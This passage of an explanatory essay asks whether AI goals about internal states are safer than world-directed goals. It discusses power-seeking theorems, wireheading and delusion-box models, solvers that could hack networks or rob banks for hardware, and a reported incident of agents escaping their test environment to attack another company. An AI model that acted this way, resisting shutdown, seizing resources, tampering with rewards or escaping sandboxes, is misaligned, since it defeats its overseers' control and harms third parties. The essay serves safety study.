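# Are Goals About an AI's Own States Safer Than Goals About the World?

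## What it means for a goal to be about the agent or about the world

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions by how well they serve some goal. A chess program is a minimal example, and a language model that works through a long software task on its own is a better one. Much of the concern about very capable agents is about which goals they will have. A recurring suggestion is that some goals are safer than others because of what they are about. An agent whose goal is for the world to be arranged in a certain way has a reason to change the world, while an agent whose goal is only a high reward signal, an accurate forecast or a good score on the task at hand may have a much weaker reason to do so, or none.

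An *internal goal* is one whose fulfilment depends only on something inside or at the edge of the agent: its inputs, its reward signal, its prediction score or the result of its own computation. A *world-directed goal* is one whose fulfilment depends on how the world is, whether or not the agent ever observes it. A goal is world-directed if a change in the rest of the universe could turn success into failure while everything inside the agent and at its sensors stayed the same. "Wants" here means a pattern in what the agent chooses and doesn't imply any feeling.

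### Reward, utility and instrumental goals

*Reward* is the number that a training process or environment sends to an agent. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that earned high reward becomes more likely. The agent may have to learn from experience what earns reward. A *utility function* is the agent's own ranking of outcomes, which it uses to choose actions. The agent weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest average. Reward and utility coincide only if the agent ranks outcomes by the reward they bring.

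An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants as a means to something else, whereas a final goal is something it wants for its own sake. Some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, are *convergent*, meaning that they help with nearly any final goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues for this with the example of a robot whose utility function counts games of chess won against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to prevent the unplugging. If the roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its utility function puts no negative weight on murder. More computing power and money for chess tutors would also help it win, which gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

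Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put this into mathematics. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, each with its own reward, and maximises reward, so in their model reward and utility are the same thing. They define the power that a state s gives the agent as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the best total reward attainable from s, R(s) is the reward for starting in s (over which the agent has no control), and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over many possible reward functions, since power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever the goal turns out to be. Suppose every state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state collects whatever that one state pays, which is 1/2 on average. An agent free to settle in the better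 of two states averages 2/3. The theorems generalise this: where one branch of the environment contains a relabelled copy of another branch's options, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Shutdown is about as small as a branch can get.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a similar result without tying it to reinforcement learning. A destroyed agent faces a single probability distribution over outcomes. A surviving agent could usually get that same distribution by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from, so an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to choose survival. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that in many of them, we can't tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants, though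 the prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Researchers dispute how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money helps with most human goals, for example, but few people rob banks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly objects that going from "survival is useful" to serious resistance to shutdown requires substantial further assumptions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that randomly chosen desires do produce biases, including towards leaving less to chance and keeping one's present desires, but these biases are much weaker than a drive to conquer.

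One of Thorstad's objections is directly relevant to internal goals. It replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, each of them a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go in. Defenders of the theorem can accept this, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply. Either way, the theorems treat a state of the agent's memory and a state of the planet alike, so they don't settle whether the argument applies to internal goals. That depends on how much of the world affects what the agent wants.

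### The robot that likes blue

The word "goal" is confusing because it can refer to two different things. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, the magnitudes by which the agent represents whether a state is valuable. For a person, eating an ice cream might be a target state, and the matching success metric is the value that a biological reward signal conveys. An agent can have both, so it matters which one its choices serve when the two favor different actions.

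Suppose three robots each have a camera, an arm and a counter in memory that tracks the number of blue things. The object robot builds a model of the world from its camera images and picks the action it expects to lead to the most blue things. The pixel robot picks actions that turn more of its camera image blue. The counter robot picks actions that raise the count. While each robot paints fences blue in front of its own camera, an observer couldn't tell them apart, because more blue fence means more blue pixels and a higher count.

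Now someone offers each robot a blue screen to hold in front of its camera. The object robot declines, because the screen is one blue thing wherever it is, and holding it up would hide the fences that still need paint. (A robot whose model left out everything outside the camera's view would be an exception, since a screen that filled the view would make its whole modeled world blue.) The pixel robot accepts, because it can do no better than having every pixel blue. After that, it only cares about keeping the screen in place. The counter robot also accepts if blue pixels drive the counter, but it would prefer write access to the counter. Once it can store the largest number that fits, it needs neither the screen nor the camera. This is called wireheading, which means getting the signal by seizing or faking it instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure.

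The object robot, by contrast, has a reason to keep its counter accurate, because a false count would mislead it into painting less. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) likewise expected almost all systems to protect their "utility measurement systems" from corruption, along with their utility functions.

The object robot's goal can be about the world even though the robot consults only a model inside its own head. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) defends this view using a robot that collects stamps. Philosophers who look inside it conclude that it cannot be after real stamps and must be maximising an internal stamp counter. Soares replies that this only replaces one unexplained act of choosing with another. The robot predicts how many stamps there would be after each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It never searches for actions that would raise a counter.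 The object robot's behaviour supports the same conclusion, because it too consults only its model and still refuses the blue screen.

Some machines have neither kind of goal. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay by Scott Alexander, a robot sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at whatever looks blue enough. If somebody sets up a hologram or puts colour-reversing lenses on the camera, the robot keeps firing even though this does nothing to reduce the amount of blue. Alexander concluded that the robot, which had looked like a destroyer of blue objects, minimises nothing and just runs its program. The screen test is informative only for systems that choose actions by predicting their results.

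### The experience machine

People distinguish between the object robot and the pixel robot in their own lives. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers whether they would plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experience they liked. A person in the machine would seem to be making friends or writing a fine novel, but would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes on their skull. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Weijers preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) report in *Nozick's experience machine* that 71% of their subjects preferred reality when given a shorter version of the scenario.

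The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by telling people that they were already in the machine and could leave. When they were told nothing about the life outside, 54% chose reality, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. The share was 13% when real life meant a maximum security prison and 50% when it meant being a multi-millionaire artist in Monaco. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) attributes the original refusals at least partly to status quo bias and risk aversion. The reversed case damages Nozick's argument, because an attachment to reality strong enough to explain 84% refusing to enter the machine ought to have led more people to leave it. The distinction itself still holds, since everyone in these studies could tell a friendship from the experience of one. The survey results only challenge claims about how much weight people give to the difference.

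### Kinds of internal goal, and three questions about any goal

The internal goals that come up most often in the literature are these:

- a certain pattern of inputs, or a high reward signal, as with the pixel robot;
- a good prediction score, meaning a close match between the agent's forecasts and what it later observes;
- the answer to a formal problem, such as a proof or the best move in a position, which is a result of the agent's own computation;
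- a high score on the present step or episode, an episode being the set of actions that share one reward.

The last of these is really a reward goal with a deadline, and the deadline may matter more than the reward. Discussions of whether internal goals are safe often conflate three questions that have separate answers.

One question is which variable the goal refers to: the fences, the pixels or the counter. The definitions of internal and world-directed goals settle only this question.

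Goals also differ in how long a stretch of time they cover. A pixel robot that cares only about the next second has no motive to guard its screen next year, while one that wants blue pixels for as long as possible has a strong one. World-directed goals can be short-term too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, uses the stock example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, for which survival is useful only until the errand is done. Broadly scoped goals, by contrast, create instrumental goals on much larger scales and over much longer periods. So some of the safety that people attribute to internal goals may come from those goals being short-term. Caring only about the present step or episode is usually called myopia.

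Knowing which variable a goal is about also doesn't tell us which causal routes the agent will use to affect it. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. An observer presses a reward button on seeing the apricot. The designers intended the agent to get reward by delivering the apricot, but a capable agent could get the same reward by making a fake that fools the observer, taking control of the button, changing how a press registers, or taking over the reward channel itself.

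Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts agents that predict what reward they will receive with agents that judge each plan by their current utility function. Agents of the second kind gain nothing by tampering with their utility function, because they judge the tampering by the function they already have. But if that function is computed from camera images, an agent told to build bridges can still score well by playing a video of bridge-building to its own camera.

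### Confinement and the training signal

An internal goal limits what an agent tries to achieve, while confinement, such as a sealed room or a computer with no network, limits what it can do. A design may use both, and *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* describes its "setup", the physical surroundings of the computer, separately from the algorithm that runs on it. An object robot in a locked room still has the goal of making the fences outside blue, so good behaviour inside the room is poor evidence about its goal.

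The training signal also differs from the goal. Training a system on reward does not necessarily make it want reward. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This has both good and bad implications for the safety of internal goals, because an agent may not adopt a badly chosen reward as its goal, but it also may not adopt a reward that was chosen because wanting it would be harmless.

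### The safety claim as premises

The idea that internal goals are safer is a live proposal. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests deliberately giving a model a relatively safe, satisfiable motive before reinforcement learning begins. When flawed rewards then pay the model for cheating, training might strengthen that motive and not a more dangerous one. An argument of this sort rests on three premises:

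1. An internal goal is cheap to satisfy.
2. It gives the agent no reason to change the world.
3. Training can produce an agent that has it.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score. Developers can grant this at almost no cost and without changing the deployed model. A desire to influence the deployed model is harder to satisfy, as is a desire for reward as a means to long-term power. Redwood Research's test is to offer the AI trades and find the guaranteed payment it values about as much as, say, a 99% chance of getting the cheaply satisfied outcome it wants most.

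A goal that is easy to satisfy may still give an agent reasons to act on the world. If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, imagines a superintelligence that wants only for one car to be red. It could still spend resources on making extra sure the car was red and on defences against anyone with blue paint. Redwood Research argues that a satisfied AI should not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds its level of satisfaction multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep giving it what it wants. At 99% satisfaction and 90% confidence, that threshold is about 89%, so it protects people only from agents that doubt they would win. Redwood Research grants that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would remain at high risk of taking control, so the two positions are closer than they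 look.

The premise about training is the hardest to check because it concerns everything the agent wants, not just the motive its developers meant to instil. In an example from Redwood Research, 90% of an AI's motives take few resources to satisfy and 10% are ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the first group, the AI acts almost entirely on the ambitious ones, though it could still lose its payments if someone caught it.

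## Goals of solving a formal problem

Finding the answer to a formal problem seems the least likely of all the internal goals to cause trouble. For example, a factory might use a linear program to find which mix of products earns the most from a fixed stock of materials. Once someone has written down the prices and limits, the best mix follows by arithmetic, and nothing that happens afterwards can make a wrong answer right. It is hard to see why a machine that finds such answers would ever do anything else, however good it became at finding them.

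### Two senses of "optimizer"

In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), Joar Skalse argued that AI researchers use “optimizer” for two different things. Some optimizers solve a stated computational problem. Examples are linear program solvers and SAT solvers, which look for variable values that make a logical formula true. Other optimizers push their surroundings in a particular direction, as people do. The first kind are called *solvers* here, and the second kind *agents*.

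A system can search for the best solution to a formal problem without steering its environment, and vice versa. If someone connects a linear program solver to the motors of a simulated robot, the robot will move, but there is no reason to expect its movements to achieve anything unless the wiring is unusually clever. A simple reinforcement learner may only keep a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation, yet it will learn to steer its environment quite reliably without searching for a best solution.

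Skalse criticized a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about "tool AI", software that people use as an instrument and that isn't supposed to act on its own. Bostrom imagines software sophisticated enough to manage its own search, planning which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. While looking for a plan that is likely enough to produce a solution in the allotted time, it might come across one that begins with getting more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt. Skalse objected that the passage starts by describing a very good solver and ends by describing an agent, without explaining the change, and knew of no good argument that power alone could cause it. A system can run an extremely strong search without choosing its output based on how that output will affect its surroundings.

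### Selection and control

Abram Demski commented that this was the same distinction Demski had drawn in *Selection vs Control*, which uses examples instead of formal definitions to split the idea of an optimizer into two clusters. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, repeats Demski's example of control, a heat-seeking missile that keeps steering towards more heat. Its own example of selection is a person who looks for the target using a device that can teleport them to any point in space and back.

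The missile has one flight and can't take back a wrong turn, whereas the person with the teleporter can try a place, reject it and try another. A linear program solver can also reject candidates, and it can discard a million of them without harming anyone. But Demski's distinction doesn't match Skalse's exactly. The person with the teleporter uses selection but still moves about in the physical world, and a driver who imagines ten routes and takes the best one uses selection to choose the route and control to drive it. Skalse's distinction is more useful for judging the safety of a mathematical goal because it is about what the system changes, whereas Demski's is mainly about how a search works.

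One commenter on Skalse's post suggested that the difference lies in what information the system has about its environment. Suppose someone encoded the dynamics of the world as a logical formula and used a super-powerful SAT solver to find actions that would achieve some goal. The solver would work exactly as before, but its output would now be a plan for changing the world. When another commenter asked about a solver that finds such plans but doesn't execute them, the first was inclined to still call it a solver. That seems right, though it could still be dangerous for someone to carry out a plan they don't understand.

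### A computation is also a physical process

Another commenter denied that pure solvers exist, arguing that, strictly speaking, a computer never runs an algorithm. It moves matter around in a way that people can match, step by step, to the algorithm they had in mind, and the match covers only part of what the machine does. On this view, every solver is an agent that guardrails confine to a small part of the world, and the only open question is how much it affects the rest.

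Skalse had anticipated something like this and asked readers to compare a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. Both are physical objects that rearrange their own memory, but they plainly differ in something other than power, since the first might be the better solver. Another reply in the same discussion distinguished changing the world from steering it. Any computer affects its surroundings just by running. A program might blow a fuse every time it starts, but that doesn't make it an agent unless something in it picks actions because they blow fuses. When a program looks for a short route on a map it has been given, the feedback comes from inside the computer, so the search favours only certain states of the computer.

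This answers the claim that every solver is already an agent, but it doesn't show that leaks are harmless. Skalse agreed that people should examine them case by case. A leak becomes dangerous when the search can favour candidates that exploit it. For most formal problems it can't, because the candidates are lists of numbers and the score depends only on those numbers. This reasoning doesn't apply when the candidates are themselves programs.

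### The solver that buys hardware

Suppose a solver, before starting on a hard problem, searches for the program that will deliver the answer soonest. One commenter described how this could go wrong. One candidate program runs electricity through the computer so that it gives off radio waves, which the program uses to get onto the internet through a nearby wireless router. It then breaks into a bank account and orders better hardware for someone to deliver and plug in. The solver picks this program because, by calculating the answer on the new hardware, it finishes sooner than a program that had simply started work. The commenter pointed out that the solver would be optimizing the world for solving its problem, not for putting the solution into effect.

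The same commenter suggested, as a remedy, replacing actual speed with a fixed function that estimates speed, as theorists do when they count the steps an algorithm needs. An example with invented numbers shows why this works. If the calculation takes 10¹⁷ steps and the old computer performs 10⁹ steps a second, a program that simply runs the calculation finishes in about three years. The hardware-buying program spends 10¹² steps on its scheme, waits a week for the delivery, and then runs the same calculation on a machine a thousand times faster. It finishes in a little over eight days, but it rates worse when steps are counted because it uses 10¹² more of them.

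The estimate has to be a property of the program as written. If it counted only the steps performed on the original computer, the hardware-buying program would score even better, because it moves nearly all the work elsewhere. Clock time is a fact about the world, and it depends on processors, deliveries and bank accounts. Bostrom's passage also involves clock time, since its software looks for a plan that is likely to succeed within the allotted time. The passage therefore gives more support than Skalse allowed for the step from solver to agent, but that support comes from the criterion, and greater power only makes the system better at meeting that criterion.

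Another reply was that the search component of a powerful AI need not be powerful in every respect. The whole system may have a detailed model of the world while the part that ranks programs has no access to it, so that part can't predict that a radio signal would lead to a delivery. The commenter who had proposed the scenario answered that the chosen program could use its hardware as makeshift sensors and build its own world model. That is conceivable, but the search would still have to pick such a program. It could find one by luck, without predicting anything, if it tests candidates by running and timing them. If it instead scores their text with a fixed formula, it wouldn't favor a program that reaches outside the computer.

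### A learner that models itself

In the discussion under Skalse's post, Steven Byrnes gave what he thought was an example of a solver turning into an agent because it had become powerful enough. His example was a self-supervised learner, which trains by hiding parts of its data from itself and guessing what they are. The data set is fixed and loaded in advance, and the task doesn't involve interacting with anything.

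In Byrnes's scenario, a strong enough learner, with a lot of knowledge about the world in its data and some ability to examine itself, works out that it is an AI. It forms hypotheses about where it is running, then considers that its own operations might affect the data it receives through some unintended route, such as radio signals. If it bases its guesses on certain kinds of heuristics, it could end up choosing those guesses partly for their downstream effects on itself. Byrnes said he wasn't very confident about any of this.

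The argument depends mostly on its last step. A learner can know that a guess could have effects without choosing the guess because of them, and a training rule that compares each guess with a stored answer doesn't obviously favour learners that choose guesses for their effects. With a fixed data set, the stored answers also stay the same whatever the learner transmits, so its hypothesis about influencing them would be false unless the signals reached the storage or the people who choose the next batch. (A forecaster whose answers people read can affect what it forecasts much more easily.) Still, Byrnes's case requires only a learner with a good model of itself and a method of guessing that its designers don't fully understand. It doesn't need an explicit goal of changing the world or a clock in the scoring rule, so it is harder to rule out by design than the hardware-buying solver.

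### Training can replace a solver with an agent

Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Skalse on a paper about optimizers that arise inside trained systems, granted that a solver generally won't rewrite itself into an agent on its own. But training can turn a solver into an agent even if the solver has no desires. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its score. Hubinger thought it very likely that, in many cases, this would produce a solver early in training and an agent later.

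Hubinger added that a solver can be a problem even if it never becomes an agent. Every search procedure has an objective, and training may produce one that matches the intended objective only under training conditions. Under other conditions, the system could search just as capably for the wrong thing. But it would probably have to be an agent to deceive its trainers about its objective.

The likelihood of this kind of replacement depends on what the training rewards. A commenter compared the jump from solver to agent with evolution, which continued as usual for ages before producing people who went to the moon. Skalse replied that evolution selects organisms for how well they act on their environment, not for how well they solve stated problems. Evolution is therefore weak evidence about what selecting for better solvers would produce. By the same reasoning, Hubinger's concern applies more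 strongly to a system that earns its score through long sequences of actions than to one that submits a proof and learns only whether the proof is valid.

### The machine that wants to settle the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known story about a mathematical goal going wrong concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, is usually credited with suggesting that an AI designed to solve it might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. In Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

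Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on whether the machine wants to solve the problem for its own sake or to serve another goal. If it wants to prove the hypothesis because somebody asked for a proof, destroying that person defeats the purpose. A machine could still make this mistake through ignorance or by not looking far enough ahead, but Yudkowsky expected such mistakes to become rarer as AI became more intelligent, and smaller ones to show up in the laboratory first. The catastrophe becomes a real prospect if the proof is the machine's only final goal, which leaves out the context that a human mathematician takes for granted, including the need for someone to report the answer to.

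Skalse's distinction separates the cases further. Suppose the machine is a program that generates possible proofs one after another and checks each of them. Making it a billion times faster only gets it through the list sooner. It never evaluates a plan to take over a power station, because it evaluates only possible proofs. If it can't find a proof, it keeps running until someone stops it.

Suppose the machine ranks its actions by how likely each is to end with a valid proof in its memory. This is still an internal goal, since a valid proof in memory would fulfil it whatever had happened elsewhere. But whether the machine gets the proof depends on electricity, hardware and the people who could switch it off. Minsky's machine is of this kind, and it has the usual instrumental goals. Yudkowsky observes that these would not last forever. Finding a proof is a one-time goal that no later event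 can undo, so the machine has no use for its own survival afterwards. This limits how long the danger lasts but not how large it gets, because even a tiny gain in the chance of success would justify using up another planet if nothing in the goal counts against it.

If its goal were purely mathematical in a stricter sense, the machine would have no reason to do anything. The machine's actions can't change whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a utility function that depended only on the hypothesis's truth would rank them all equally. Minsky's machine acts because its goal is for a proof to appear in a particular computer, which is a physical event.

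### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to patient prompting of an unreleased model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says he started from two ideas found in a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem, after which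 Claude got far ahead of him.

Proving the hypothesis didn't require a planet's worth of computers, and a system able to help prove it didn't try to acquire that many. The proof is much weaker evidence about what Minsky's machine would do. Anthropic didn't build Claude with a proof as its only final goal, and a mathematician chose the problem and helped to steer the work. The available computing power also turned out to be enough, whereas Minsky's machine is dangerous because it judges that what it has is not enough.

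An earlier attempt comes closer to that situation. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked about the hypothesis, failed to resolve it but found a different new result while trying. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. This fits Yudkowsky's case of a machine that pursues a proof because somebody asked for one. But this is only one episode, and other AI agents have behaved much worse when they fell short. That same month, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI had unintentionally given its agents tasks with no legitimate solution. Hundreds of them broke out of their test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, noted that they also worked hard to get better internet access because it might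 be generally useful. Those agents weren't trying to prove a theorem, but they show that an agent given a narrow task can start seeking resources when it can't complete the task directly.

Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who was alarmed by the proof because he thought the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. That worry is about capability, and it would apply even if every system involved were a pure solver.

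### When a mathematical goal leads to action

A mathematical goal leads to deliberate action in the world only if the system has options with physical effects and chooses among them by a measure that those effects can change. Elapsed time and the probability of ever finishing are such measures, but the number of steps in a written program is not. The part of the system that chooses must also be able to tell which options score well, either by predicting their effects or by trying them. Finally, there must be something to gain, which usually means that the system has less computing power or time than the problem needs.

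A solver can be good at mathematics without meeting any of these conditions, so Skalse was right that power alone doesn't turn a solver into an agent. But people have reasons to build systems that do meet them. One commenter on Skalse's post gave the example of an AI that searches for a cure for cancer. A cure that is very expensive or damages the patient's mind is not much use, so the developers would want the AI to know about prices, side effects and public opinion. An AI that knows this much can probably also work out that nobody will be cured if it is turned off before it finishes. Whether it tries to prevent that depends on whether it ranks cures or ranks its own actions by the chance that they lead to a cure. Developers who write the search themselves can choose which it ranks, but those who train a general-purpose system and give it tools have to infer this from its behavior.

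## Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

An agent that ranks its actions by the reward they will bring may get the most reward most easily by physically changing the reward signal itself. This is called wireheading, a term that goes back to the rats with wires in their brains that Olds and Milner described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

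### The rats

James Olds went to McGill University in 1953, where Peter Milner taught him to implant electrodes. According to *James Olds*, Thompson's (1999) memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Olds was aiming for a rat's midbrain when one electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. Whenever that rat walked into corner A of a large box, the experimenters gave it a mild shock through the electrode, and it kept coming back to corner A. By the next day they could lead it to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. They gave it the shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, without ever reaching the food.

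In a later test, a rat could stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever. After a few minutes of learning, it pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenters cut the current after half an hour, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Rats with electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus pressed 2,000 times an hour. Some critics suspected that the pressing was a kind of seizure, but Olds showed that rats would learn a maze for the stimulation much as hungry rats learn one for food.

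People put the wire in the rats' brains and supplied the lever. The rats didn't discover their own reward system and look for a way to stimulate it. A capable AI might find such a lever by itself, which raises the question of whether it would want to press it.

### A universal agent and a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this question using variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards a program as soon as it contradicts what the agent has seen. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what an extremely good planner would do with a given goal.

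At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the record of all these so far is its history, h. Three things define the agent. A prior, ρ, gives the probability of each possible environment before the agent has seen anything. A utility function, u, assigns a number to each history. A horizon function, w, sets how much the utility at each future step counts. The value of a history is then

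v(h) = w × u(h) + the highest v(ha) among the available actions a

where v(ha) is the average value of the histories that could follow action a, weighted by how likely each next observation is. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense. Between it and the agent sits a *delusion box*, an imagined device that lets the agent set its own observations to whatever it likes. Each step goes like this:

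1. The agent outputs a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation.
3. The box runs the program on that observation and passes the result to the agent.

At first the program leaves observations unchanged, and the agent doesn't know that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent then explores enough to become as confident of the box's existence as each argument requires. They use the box to represent any shortcut that an agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. In this part of their paper, nothing can damage the agent or switch it off.

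They compared four agents, which differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each counting half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
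| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), or minus the prior probability of the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

All four goals are internal, since each depends only on the agent's history and on what the agent makes of it.

Ring and Orseau mostly present their conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than as theorems. Hibbard (2012) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. But the arguments don't rely on AIXI's particular prior, so they apply to a wide range of planners.

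### When the reward agent uses the box

The reward agent can program the box to replace the reward in every observation with 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on p, the probability it gives to the box existing, and r, the average reward it expects without using the box.

If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least p × 1 per step, because it gets full reward if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1. The last term is generous, since it supposes that in a world without a box the agent would earn full reward by honest means. The agent uses the box once the first figure is larger:

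p > pr + (1 − p)

p(2 − r) > 1

p > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that expects 0.9 does so once p exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Doing well at the intended task delays the switch, but unless the agent already expects perfect reward, the threshold is below 1 and enough exploration can push p past it.

The agent will switch no later than this, and it may switch much earlier. Suppose it can send a program to the box and carry on with its ordinary work in the same step, so that it loses nothing by trying if there is no box. Then it expects p + (1 − p)r from trying and r from not trying, so trying is worthwhile however small p is.

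The argument is less secure because AIXI doesn't always explore enough to find the best course of action. A reward agent might therefore leave its inputs alone only because it never became confident that the box exists.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, presents a simplified version of AIXI that runs in a web browser, where users can watch it wirehead. In the standard setup, the agent moves around a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, losing a point for every move and looking for a dispenser that gives 100 points three times out of four. For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a square that alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶, which is more than the agent would get on average from 100 trillion steps at the dispenser.

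The agent, which planned six moves ahead, searched for the dispenser normally until the special square came within range, then went straight to the square. Afterwards it did nothing useful, because every action brought the same enormous reward. Since it headed for a square it had never visited, its model presumably already included what the square does. The demonstration supports the claim that a planner will take such an opportunity when it sees one, but doesn't test whether the agent would discover it by itself. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami later used the same software in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019) to study agents that are less cleanly separated from their environment and can modify parts of themselves.

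### Goals that refer to observations

Giving an agent a definite task instead of a reward doesn't ensure that it will leave the box alone. The goal-seeking agent has a task, but the task counts as finished when a certain pattern appears in the agent's observations. If the task is to build a bridge, a video of a bridge is enough, as it was for Demski's bridge-builder.

Suppose each step of delay halves the value of success, the shortest series of observations that meets the goal takes n steps, and building the bridge takes L steps. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, programming the box to show the right images is worth at least p × 2^(−n). Building the bridge is worth at most 2^(−L), whether or not the box exists. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 2^(n − L). If the images take 3 steps and the bridge takes 10, this threshold is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. If the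 bridge takes only one step longer than the images, the threshold is 50%.

These thresholds are low because the agent is extremely impatient. A patient agent would use the box only if it thought it was more likely to succeed with the box than to finish the bridge. Patience would make the goal-seeker slower to cheat, but it still wouldn't care about the bridge.

A prediction-seeking agent can make fewer errors by using a delusion box than by learning its environment. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it has learned environment q, where ρ(q) is the environment's prior probability, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities. If the agent's true environment has a prior of 2^(−1000), and all environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior of 2^(−20), the agent will need about 20 errors to become convinced that it has a box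 and about 1,000 to learn the details of its world. It can avoid most of the remaining 980 errors by programming the box to show something predictable.

Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have to overwrite their observations, so they stop receiving information about the world. The reward agent has to overwrite only its reward. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. They also argue that such an agent would behave as if survival were its only aim once its surroundings could alter its code, so keeping these abilities could matter a good deal for safety.

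It is debatable whether all three cases are wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) says that for the reward agent, whose action raises the reward it observes, the box is precisely analogous to the rat's lever. The other agents have no reward signal, so applying the analogy to them is an extrapolation, though Hibbard finds it natural.

### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

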